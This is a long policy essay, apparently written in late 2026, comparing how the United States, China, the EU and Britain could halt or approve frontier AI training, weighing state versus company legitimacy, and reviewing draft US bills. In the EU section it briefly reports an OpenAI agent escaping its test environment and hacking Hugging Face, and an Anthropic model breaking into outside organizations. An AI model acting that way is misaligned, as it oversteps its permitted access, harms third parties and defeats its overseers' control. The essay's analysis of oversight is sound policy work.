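Experiments below the threshold would narrow these leads, but the leads would be wider if the fifth project also received its rivals' chips. A 14-day halt would matter little at either rate. At the slower rate, well-funded companies might close even the gap left by the tariff timetable.

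At the faster rate, how soon the first judge rules matters more than the final ruling. After 324 days the Supreme Court could let the four companies resume training, but it could not make up the time they had lost, and it would have no obvious legal ground for ordering the fifth project to delete what it had built. The companies might seek compensation, though the justices noted in 1952 that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover money for an unlawful seizure.

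## State control over AI in China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

American courts can overrule a president who halts AI training, though perhaps months too late. Chinese, European and British authorities have different powers over developers and face different checks. The important questions in each system are who can stop a model, under which law, whether the power covers training or only release, and who can reverse the decision.

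### Permission to launch a model in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), both a state regulator and a Communist Party office, can keep a model off the Chinese market. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilize people. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company files its algorithm with the central CAC and the generative service with the provincial office. A company that only builds an app on someone else's filed model needs a simpler registration, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*.

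A company cannot lawfully launch such a service without this filing. The assessment is partly political. Technical requirements from 2024 list content that models must not produce, including calls to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. In testing, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Chinese officials therefore already require that a model not help people oppose the government before it can be released.

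Companies had completed filings for 748 services by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Six months later, AppInChina put the total at 988. These totals exclude refusals and delays, so they are a poor measure of how strict the CAC is.

The Interim Measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model and use it internally to build its successor without filing anything. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law requires the state to strengthen its monitoring and supervision of AI risks, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Officials could cite the amendment if they wrote rules for training, but it does not itself require a license.

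### How the Chinese state directs private developers

Chinese officials can influence training in less formal ways. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had encouraged DeepSeek, a privately owned developer, to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems, went back to Nvidia's chips for training, and launched the model later than planned. The following month the newspaper reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. Both reports relied on anonymous sources. If they are right, officials affected the training of a new model without owning the company or rejecting an application.

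The state also influences companies' staff and owners. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. In 2026 Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent tool with Chinese founders, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). Company law requires firms to accommodate Communist Party branches. State funds hold stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat.

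The state is still not the main owner, and founders and investors keep most of the profits. But China's many competing developers all answer to what is in effect a single approver, because the same state decides on filings, foreign travel and the sale of companies, and has a say over chips. A founder has to consider this before refusing an informal request. American companies under soft nationalization face similar pressure, but they can sue, complain publicly or ask Congress for help.

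A Chinese company can sue an agency over an ordinary administrative decision, but not over acts of state in fields such as national defense, and judges work under the Party's leadership. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, is the highest organ of state power on paper, but in 2018 its members voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish presidential term limits. President Xi Jinping therefore does not need control over AI to survive an election. He still depends on censors, police officers and soldiers to carry out his orders, and loyal AI could reduce that dependence.

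### What Xi and Trump said about human control

Xi and President Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. In the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and "确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下." The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), translates this as "ensure that AI always remains under human control."

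Both versions present this as Xi's view of what the countries should do, not as a joint commitment. In the Chinese account, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence," his term for AI. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither official Chinese account mentions this agreement.

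Keeping AI under human control would not prevent a head of state from entrenching his power. An army of robots that obeyed only him would be under human control, and so would a model that censored his critics on his orders. Xi's wording is about AI that escapes everyone's control, and it does not specify who should control AI or who may overrule them.

### The European Commission and the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk," which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, so the Commission can learn of a model before its training ends. The developer must also assess and reduce the model's risks, but does not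 need permission to train it.

The European Commission can demand information, test a model and require the developer to reduce its risks. Under *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

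These enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. A month earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, had amended the act, mainly to make it easier to apply. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the amendment also strengthened the AI Office by giving it sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a model from the developer's own corporate group.

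*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a separate set of procedural rules, allows intrusive evaluations. The European Commission may ask for a model's weights and for all the access that the developer's employees have, and may require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. A developer could argue that the Commission cannot give itself this last power through procedural rules, but no court has decided the point.

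### Whether the AI Act covers training

Article 2(8) of the act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Yet Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to address risks that may stem from a model's "development." One reading that reconciles the two is that a developer that sells a model in Europe must account for how it made that model, but has no such duty for a model it never sells or uses.

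*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the act can also apply when a company uses a model inside its own business. Another exemption, for models that serve only scientific research and development, is narrow on this reading. A model that also handled customer support would not qualify, but one used only to build its successor might, so the act could miss the use that matters most for self-improvement. A recital, which guides judges but does not bind them, also suggests that some purely internal uses do not count as placing a model on the market.

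The Commission is now testing these limits. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organizations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded information. Some lawyers think the research exemption puts such tests beyond the Office's reach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by December 6 the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. People familiar with the plans said the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

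If the Commission's view prevails, it will have more say over what happens inside a laboratory, and it might even argue that pausing training is a way to reduce a systemic risk. But its clearest powers concern the market. A spokesman said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases," as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A company that obeyed a recall would lose only its European customers and could keep training its next model in Texas.

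The AI Office also has few people for this work. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

### Appeals in the European Union

A developer normally has the right to respond before the Commission acts, except in an emergency. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the documents mentioned in them, with confidential passages removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file without redactions. An American company that fought a classified order might have far weaker rights to respond and see the evidence.

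The developer can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can also change the amount of a fine. A lawsuit does not suspend the decision, but a judge can if the developer shows urgency and a serious legal argument. A final ruling often takes years, so a request to suspend the decision could matter more than the judgment.

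The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. The Commission also has no army or police force, so it could do little to entrench itself with a compliant AI model. National governments do have these forces, and the AI Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Act would therefore not stop a European prime minister from buying robot soldiers that obeyed a single person.

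### British powers over deals and emergencies

The United Kingdom has no law that specifically lets ministers approve frontier models. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models that developers agree to share. Parliament has given it no power to demand a model, delay a launch or stop a training run. If a test raised serious concerns, ministers would have to find another law that let them act.

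One law the UK government could use to control AI is the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Buyers must notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI. Ministers can block the deal, set conditions or order the buyer to undo it. They can also intervene when someone acquires a valuable asset or technique. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to a Chinese company.

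This act applies only to changes of control, so ministers cannot use it to review a developer's training of a model on its own chips. It also doesn't cover Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because it applies only to deals from November 2020 onward. If someone bought a British developer today, however, ministers could make approval conditional on how the company secured or ran its research, and so influence its later training. A company has 28 days to ask for judicial review. In 2024 the High Court rejected the investment firm LetterOne's challenge to an order to sell a broadband company, and gave ministers wide latitude on national security.

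The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers much broader powers. In an emergency, they can make regulations with almost the same reach as an act of Parliament. These can forbid specified activities and confiscate property, with or without compensation. Ministers could use them to halt every training run in Britain and forbid staff in London to work on a run elsewhere, but could not switch off a foreign data center.

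An emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or involve war or terrorism that threatens national security. Ministers must also consider the regulations urgent and proportionate, and necessary because existing law is inadequate. Evidence that a model was about to disable the electricity grid would probably qualify, but a general worry about self-improvement might not. No government has used these emergency powers against an AI developer, and ministers relied on other laws even during the Covid pandemic.

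Britain's emergency regulations lapse unless both houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. They expire after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. Parliament can also amend or cancel them, courts can strike them down, and they may not alter the Human Rights Act. A British government must therefore win a vote to prolong its emergency powers, whereas an American president can keep them with the support of 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto if Congress votes to end them.

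A prime minister with a disciplined majority might win that vote easily. The House of Lords, which no prime minister fully controls, can also reject the regulations. It has an absolute veto over any bill to extend a parliament beyond five years, so the Commons cannot postpone the next election that way without its consent. But the Lords are unelected and might hesitate to defeat the government during a crisis.

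### The four systems compared

| System | Who can stop a model | Main legal basis | Training or release | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president and federal departments | Export, procurement and emergency laws | Release so far, and training only indirectly or on doubtful authority | Courts, perhaps after months, or Congress, usually with two-thirds of both houses |
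| China | The CAC and the Party leadership | The Interim Measures, plus informal direction | Formally release, but informally training too | No body independent of the leadership |
| European Union | The Commission | The AI Act | Release, with internal use in dispute | EU courts |
| United Kingdom | Ministers | The Civil Contingencies Act in an emergency, and the 2021 act for deals | Both in an emergency, otherwise only through deals | Parliament within days, and courts |

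The lack of any way to appeal an executive's decision looks more dangerous than a clear legal power to halt training. British ministers have the clearest such power of the four executives, but they must win a vote in both houses of Parliament almost immediately. China's published rules, much like the EU's, cover only the release of AI systems, but a Chinese developer has no way to appeal if the leadership goes beyond those rules. Four cases cannot prove this, because the political systems differ in many other ways and Britain has never used its emergency powers on AI.

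How quickly an appeal is decided matters as much as whether one is available. At a three-month doubling time, a favored developer would gain a lead of about 1.05 times during a one-week halt, and 12 times during a halt that lasted as long as the American tariff case.

Executive control can also weaken the right of appeal over time if a government uses its access to the best models to make the courts and the legislature less independent. The British vote limits the government only as long as members of the governing party are willing to vote against their own prime minister.

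## Whether an elected government has a better claim than a company

A president may have the power to stop a training run, and a company the power to start one, without either having the right to decide whether it goes ahead. Legitimacy is the right to make binding decisions for other people. Allen Buchanan's *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002) defines it as being morally justified in wielding political power, that is, in trying to be the only body that makes and enforces laws in a territory. By most democratic standards, an elected state has a better claim to this right than a company, but a president who acts alone and in secret does not automatically share that claim.

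### What gives someone the right to decide

Democratic theories offer four main grounds for legitimacy: authorization, accountability, equal say and lawful procedure. Authorization is the oldest. John Locke argued in 1690 that nobody could come under another person's political power without consenting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). Whole populations never agree unanimously, so modern democracies use elections instead. Buchanan argues that where institutions exist for voters to authorize a government, only a government they have authorized can be legitimate.

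Accountability gives people some control after the election. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) examines the power AI gives governments and companies. He argues that people hold power legitimately only if others can challenge what they decide and ultimately replace them.

Equal say means that no citizen's voice counts for more than another's. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarizes Thomas Christiano's view that institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognize. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) quotes Philip Pettit, who asks for "a system of collective control in which individuals equally share." A general election comes fairly close to this, but a shareholders' meeting does not, because a person's votes there depend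 on how many shares they own.

Lawful procedure limits even authorized decision-makers. Lazar wants rules that confine power to the minimum its purpose requires. People should know the rules in advance, and officials should treat like cases alike. Anyone facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and mount a defense.

Having the right to decide doesn't guarantee a good decision. Pettit distinguishes justice from legitimacy, and thinks a state can have either without the other. A government with the right to decide could approve a disastrous training run that a company without that right would have cancelled.

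Some philosophers give results more weight. Joseph Raz argues that someone normally has authority over you if following their directives would help you act on the reasons that already apply to you better than relying on your own judgment would. A frontier developer might appeal to this test, since its researchers understand their models better than any official does. Buchanan replies that people can have compelling reasons to take an expert's advice on astronomy or car repair without the expert having any right to rule them.

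Expertise also covers only part of the decision. Researchers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but their training doesn't prepare them to judge how much of that risk other people should bear in exchange for faster medical research. The companies also profit when a model is approved. Their knowledge is a good reason to make them testify and share their data, but a much weaker reason to let them decide.

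### The case for the state

A more capable model could put people out of work, help criminals, or escape its developer's control, and these harms would fall on people who have never used it as well as on its customers. Sam Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice." Informed people disagree about how much harm to accept, and the decision affects everyone. Elections and legislatures exist to settle such disagreements, and voters who dislike the result can remove the people responsible.

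Companies also make some rules that work much like public ones. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) points out that developers write the "constitutions" and safety layers that shape what people around the world can do with a model. It calls this public authority in practice, without the usual public authorization. Lazar likewise thinks the demands we make of states should apply to some degree wherever private power is used to govern and the stakes are comparably high.

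A company can answer that it isn't governing when it trains a model. It gives nobody orders, and people in a free society don't need a mandate from voters before they build something. This answer is plainly right for ordinary products, and Buchanan's definition supports it, since a developer doesn't try to monopolize the making of law.

However, the answer shows only that a developer may train a model as long as no law forbids it. It does not show that the public has no right to pass such a law, or that the developer may decide what the law should be. An elected legislature, unlike a company, has a right to make rules for everyone, including people who voted against it.

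The companies largely accept this in principle. OpenAI's *Our principles* commits the company to ensuring that key decisions about AI are made through democratic processes and not by AI laboratories alone.

### What a company can claim

Ownership is the most obvious basis for a company's claim. Investors paid for the chips and the researchers' salaries, and the law normally lets owners use their property as they wish. But ownership does not give them the right to put others in serious danger. For example, a regulator can ground an airline's planes even though the airline owns them.

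Customers' agreement to a company's terms seems to fall short of the consent that Locke wanted. They agreed to use an existing product, usually without being told anything about plans for its successor, and they cannot agree on behalf of other people.

Competition gives customers more influence, because they can leave. In OpenAI's November 2026 statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, credit competition with giving people choice. But that choice doesn't help people who aren't customers, and competition can put cautious companies at a disadvantage. OpenAI said that a pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost."

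A company may also refuse a contract, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted the company's limits on Claude removed. This right is worth protecting, because some abuses are harder to commit when a government has to persuade its suppliers. But the right to refuse to take part does not give a company the power to set public policy, just as a doctor who refuses to take part in executions does not get to decide whether the country has a death penalty.

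That leaves the argument that a particular company is unusually careful and open. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri considers this defense of Anthropic, which publishes the principles it trains Claude to follow, in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). He accepts that the company decides thoughtfully, but argues that "seriousness is not a substitute for legitimacy." Anthropic has experimented with public input on a model's principles, and an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is supposed to hold it to its mission. Both may improve its decisions, but voters did not choose the trustees and cannot remove them.

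### One branch is not the whole state

The argument so far favors the state, which Buchanan distinguishes from the government. The state is a lasting structure of institutions, while the government consists of the people who currently fill its most important posts. An executive that wants approval power will be tempted to equate itself with the state, but a president holds only one post in a structure that gives other powers to Congress and the courts. Showing that the American state may decide on successor training therefore does not show that the president may.

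Defenders of presidential control can reply that the president and vice president are the only officials the whole country votes for, and that Congress is too slow for a technology that changes within months. Congress also hands many decisions to the executive because it cannot make them all itself.

Delegation is the best of these replies, but it gives the president only as much authority as the statute grants. The national vote is a weaker argument, because the same voters also elected a Congress and gave it the power to make laws. A president who acts against its wishes is setting one public mandate against another. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff observes that no state we know of has authority over all its subjects on every issue on which it makes law, and it would be strange if one official had more authority than a whole state.

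The need to act quickly can justify a short, public halt by the executive while Congress considers the matter. It is a poor argument for permanent executive control, because Congress can decide in advance who should judge training runs and by what standard, even if it cannot judge every run itself.

### Voters cannot judge a secret decision

Lazar asks readers to imagine a town that deputizes 100 special constables to issue penalties for littering. A computer picks them at random and notifies only them, and nobody keeps a list. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. You have no way to find out whether he is a constable, and Lazar concludes that even if he is, the town has failed to give him authority over you.

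More broadly, he compares authorization with consent. People can't properly consent to something without knowing what it is, and they can't change their minds unless they know they have consented. Similarly, voters can't approve or withdraw a power they don't know their president is using. A president who secretly let one developer train a successor AI while holding back its rivals would be using an authority that nobody had knowingly granted.

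Democracies have to keep some secrets, such as their war plans. Lazar's theory allows this because the public does not need an explanation of every decision. It can be enough that a reasonably competent citizen can check how the system of decisions works. By that standard, an approval system could keep its technical details secret as long as someone independent saw them and the public knew that the power existed, who held it, what law it came from and what standards applied.

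The independent overseers must also understand what they see. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* announced tools, training and expertise for the public bodies that check how governments use AI for security. This support could make a closed hearing more than a formality, but it would be safer if those bodies did not have to rely on a company whose products they may be examining.

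Secrecy counts against companies too. Lazar notes that when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it would not disclose the model's training data or even its number of parameters. But a company that keeps its own training run secret cannot order its competitors to stop theirs.

### No mandate covers preventing the next free election

Lazar's comparison with consent also implies that an officeholder who uses his power to make his removal impossible destroys the basis of his own authority, since voters lend power for a term and can take it back. This is true even if he won by a landslide and most people still support him, because his supporters can't give away other citizens' right to vote him out, or the right of people who are still too young to vote.

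A president might answer with Thomas Hobbes's view that rulers remain legitimate as long as they protect their subjects. Facing a hostile power with dangerous AI, the president might then claim that survival comes before elections. This argument could justify holding power indefinitely, because the president would judge when the danger had passed and would have better AI than anyone who disagreed. Locke, by contrast, did not think political authority could ever be absolute.

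The objection doesn't apply to most decisions about training runs, because they would not affect elections, and an honest president could halt a run that really was dangerous. It clearly applies to an order that reserves the best AI for the president's own party, or that makes a model's loyalty to him a condition of approval. Gradual erosion is harder to judge, because each step may make the next election slightly less fair without preventing it. A workable test is how an approval would affect the people who could remove the president. If it would leave opposition parties, judges and journalists with much weaker AI, it needs a stronger reason and an earlier review by someone else.

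Elections are also a weak check on a president in a second term, because the US Constitution does not allow a third. Voters can punish the president's party, but they may not get the chance until long after the training run has finished.

### People abroad have no vote

The June export order cut foreign users off from Fable and Mythos, and none of them had elected anyone involved. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) treats the order as a sign of a new direction in American policy. Approvals can do more harm abroad than restrictions, because if an American agency permits a training run and the model escapes control, people in other countries will share the consequences.

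The companies have acknowledged the problem for years. According to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. The article criticizes both OpenAI and Anthropic for never asking the public about their plans. In May 2023, OpenAI repeated in *Governance of superintelligence* that people around the world should democratically set the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that it did not know how to design a mechanism for this.

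Defenders of state control can fairly reply that every large country makes decisions that affect foreigners, from interest rates to carbon emissions, and that no world parliament exists to make them. Company control would not give foreigners much say either, since a foreign customer can cancel a subscription but cannot vote on the next model. Governments can at least sign treaties and hold one another accountable.

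This seems right as a comparison between states and companies. But it also means that the US government's approval can bind only those under American law. Other governments would keep their own right to restrict the resulting model, and a decision that endangered the whole world would be more legitimate if those governments had taken part in it.

### One training run approved in three ways

Suppose a developer wants to train a model that it expects to do most of the research on the next one. Outside evaluators have studied the plan and think the danger is small but real. In one version, the company's chief executive approves the run. In another, the president approves it by secret order, without a statute, and also orders three competitors to wait. In a third, an agency approves it under a public statute, gives its reasons, and can be taken to court.

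| | Chief executive | Secret presidential order | Agency under a public statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Owners and directors, but no voters | Voters chose the president, but no law grants this power | Elected legislators granted the power openly |
| Accountability | Directors can dismiss the executive, and customers can leave | Very little until someone leaks the order | Courts can overturn the decision, and legislators can change the law |
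| Equal say | Influence depends on shares and money | Citizens voted equally for the president but cannot respond to this decision | Citizens vote equally for those who write the law |
| Lawful procedure | The company's own rules, which it can rewrite | No public rules | Published standards, written reasons and a right to appeal |

The agency has the best claim in every row. The other two are closer than the president's election might suggest. The president has some public authorization, which the chief executive lacks. But the chief executive decides for only one company, and competitors, reporters and legislators who learn of the plan remain free to respond. The president's order binds rivals who were never heard, and the government can punish them for disobeying. An order made in private and backed by state coercion is hard to defend as the more democratic choice.

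A president who acted openly would have a better case. If the order were public, gave reasons, lasted only a few weeks and went quickly to a court and to Congress, the president could argue that it preserved the status quo until those with the authority to decide had done so. Until Congress passes a statute, the choice is often between a company and an executive with doubtful legal authority, and the strength of the executive's claim depends heavily on how it acts.

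The agency has weaknesses that the table does not show. Its officials are not elected, a president may be able to replace them, and judges may defer to them on security. Industry might also shape the rules. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that tighter controls could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. The agency might also be wrong. Evaluators who thought the run too dangerous could campaign against the approval and ask a court to suspend it without denying the agency's right to decide.

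### What Amodei, Altman and Brockman have asked for

On June 10, 2026, two days before the government's order against his company, Amodei called for the government to have the legal power to block dangerous models. He compared the models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test any model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or deter deployment if it judged the danger unacceptable.

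The power would cover only those four risks, and the law would have to protect against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Both conditions fit Lazar's demand for limited power under known rules. The June proposal covered only deployment, but Amodei extended it to training and internal use in November.

He worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies," and wants checks on both. He also proposes that anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI used against them. That would help a company or an opposition party contest an official's decision.

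Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance, and they did. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* describes regulatory capture, in which established firms support rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet, and approvingly quotes a summary of Amodei's position as a plea to legislators to ban his competition. Amodei does have an interest in the outcome, but Anthropic would have to pass the same tests, and legislators can judge a rule by its contents, whoever proposed it. Suspicion of his motives is a better reason to keep the companies from writing the tests than to have no tests.

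On November 30, hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Altman and Brockman asked for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) notes that Altman runs one of the companies responsible for the pace. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what models do.

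Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Yet they address their proposal to the laboratories, which would agree on the limits among themselves. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Such an agreement might slow a dangerous race, and their offer never to build superintelligence if it meant giving up human control is serious if they keep to it. But their proposal, like Xi's call for human control, leaves open who would be in charge.

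### What polls can and cannot establish

A poll by The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast and 8% think it is developing too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think it is developing too fast. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63% from a survey in February, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

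About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But respondents had little confidence in the politicians who would have to do it. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. When asked which party would do a better job, 39% said they could trust neither, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% chose the Republicans. The difference between the parties was well within the margin of error.

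In a 2026 Pew study, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. The two questions covered different tasks, so the eight-point gap does not mean that people would rather leave decisions to companies. Democrats were also more skeptical of government regulation than Republicans, which is unusual and may reflect who was president.

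These polls measure what the sociologist Max Weber meant by legitimacy, which is whether people believe that those in charge have a right to be there. A government that few people trust with AI will find it harder to get engineers and the public to cooperate, and a legislature that ignores an eight-in-ten majority represents its voters poorly.

However, people's beliefs do not settle who has the right to decide, since people can trust a usurper or distrust an honest court. A poll also gives nobody a mandate, because the pollster chooses the questions, respondents may have thought about them for only a few seconds, and nobody has to obey the result. AP-NORC's summary reports no question about who should approve a training run. People who want AI under human control would have given the same answer whether they preferred Congress, an independent agency, the president or the companies' own engineers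 to decide.

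## Laws that would assign the approval power, and checks on its use

By early December 2026, members of Congress had drafted at least six bills that would give the government legal power over frontier models. Most would give that power to a department the president directs. Passing one could settle whether the executive may stop a model, but how much a president could abuse the power would depend on the limits written into the law.

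None of the bills is close to becoming law. They lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have a majority (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*), but the president can still veto a bill whose limits he dislikes.

The table compares six of the bills. A dash means the sponsors' summary or press account of a bill gives no detail on that point.

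| Bill | Who decides | What it covers | Standard | Emergency power | Court review | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce secretary and the department's testing center | Internal use and release, with limits that could reach training | Safety standards the government sets | The secretary can order halts | Sponsors promise "due process" | Halts almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
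| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Release | A license, after independent evaluation | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce secretary | Training, internal use and release, in an emergency | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Halts of 45 days, then 90, renewable | Federal courts in Washington | Main rules due within 180 days |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Secretary of a new AI department | Training and release | Ban on superintelligence, permits for "advanced" AI | A general pause until rules exist | – | Pause first, permits later |
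| Human Control Over AI Act | New federal agency | Training and release | The agency's safety rules | – | – | Ban on self-improving models first, approvals later |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy secretary | Release, with a duty to share information from the start of training | Taking part in tests | None | No special procedure | Testing program within 90 days |

### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. They had published an outline two weeks earlier and were still asking experts for advice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act stronger than the MONITOR and FRONTIER acts. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

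The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company used it internally or released it. For self-improvement, the testing before internal use matters most. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people.

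The draft goes further by giving two powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

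An inspector could check most bounds on inputs, such as chips, electricity and the number of AI agents doing research, before a run begins. Bounds on capability growth could be checked only by testing, after at least part of the training has happened. The measurement is also open to argument. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a company could be within a limit on one analysis and far over it on another. An official who chose the analysis would therefore largely determine whether the company had complied.

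Bounds could favor one developer without forcing any developer to halt a run. Suppose two companies start with equal capability, and CAISI accepts a bound that lets one double its capability every six months and the other every eight. After two years the first has grown 16-fold and the second 8-fold, so the first is twice as capable.

Setting the same maximum growth rate for every company would prevent this, but it would also protect the lead of whichever company was ahead when the rule began. A developer with twice its rival's capability would keep that ratio as long as both grew at the maximum rate. An equal cap on the computing power each company uses for AI research, which is close to what Lifland prefers, would let weaker companies catch up.

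The oversight requirement could mean, for example, that a person must approve every large experiment. This would protect against a small group using AI to build a model in secret, since more employees would have to know about it. But people who approve hundreds of experiments a day will stop reading them, so CAISI would have to check how long reviewers spent on each one and how often they refused approval.

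The draft's main weakness is its timetable. Most measures would take effect only after 18 months, while the commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately. A capability that doubled every three months would grow 64-fold in those 18 months. At Jaffe and Sherburn's longer doubling time of 14.6 months, it would grow about 2.4-fold.

The gap would also give the secretary more than a year in which to stop models before most of the standards and evaluators that should inform such decisions were in place. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency authority as a targeted one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." But the authority would belong to the office from which Lutnick sent the June letter to Anthropic. If Congress passed the act in the spring of 2027,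 the full system would begin in the autumn of 2028, around the time of the next presidential election.

### MONITOR and FRONTIER

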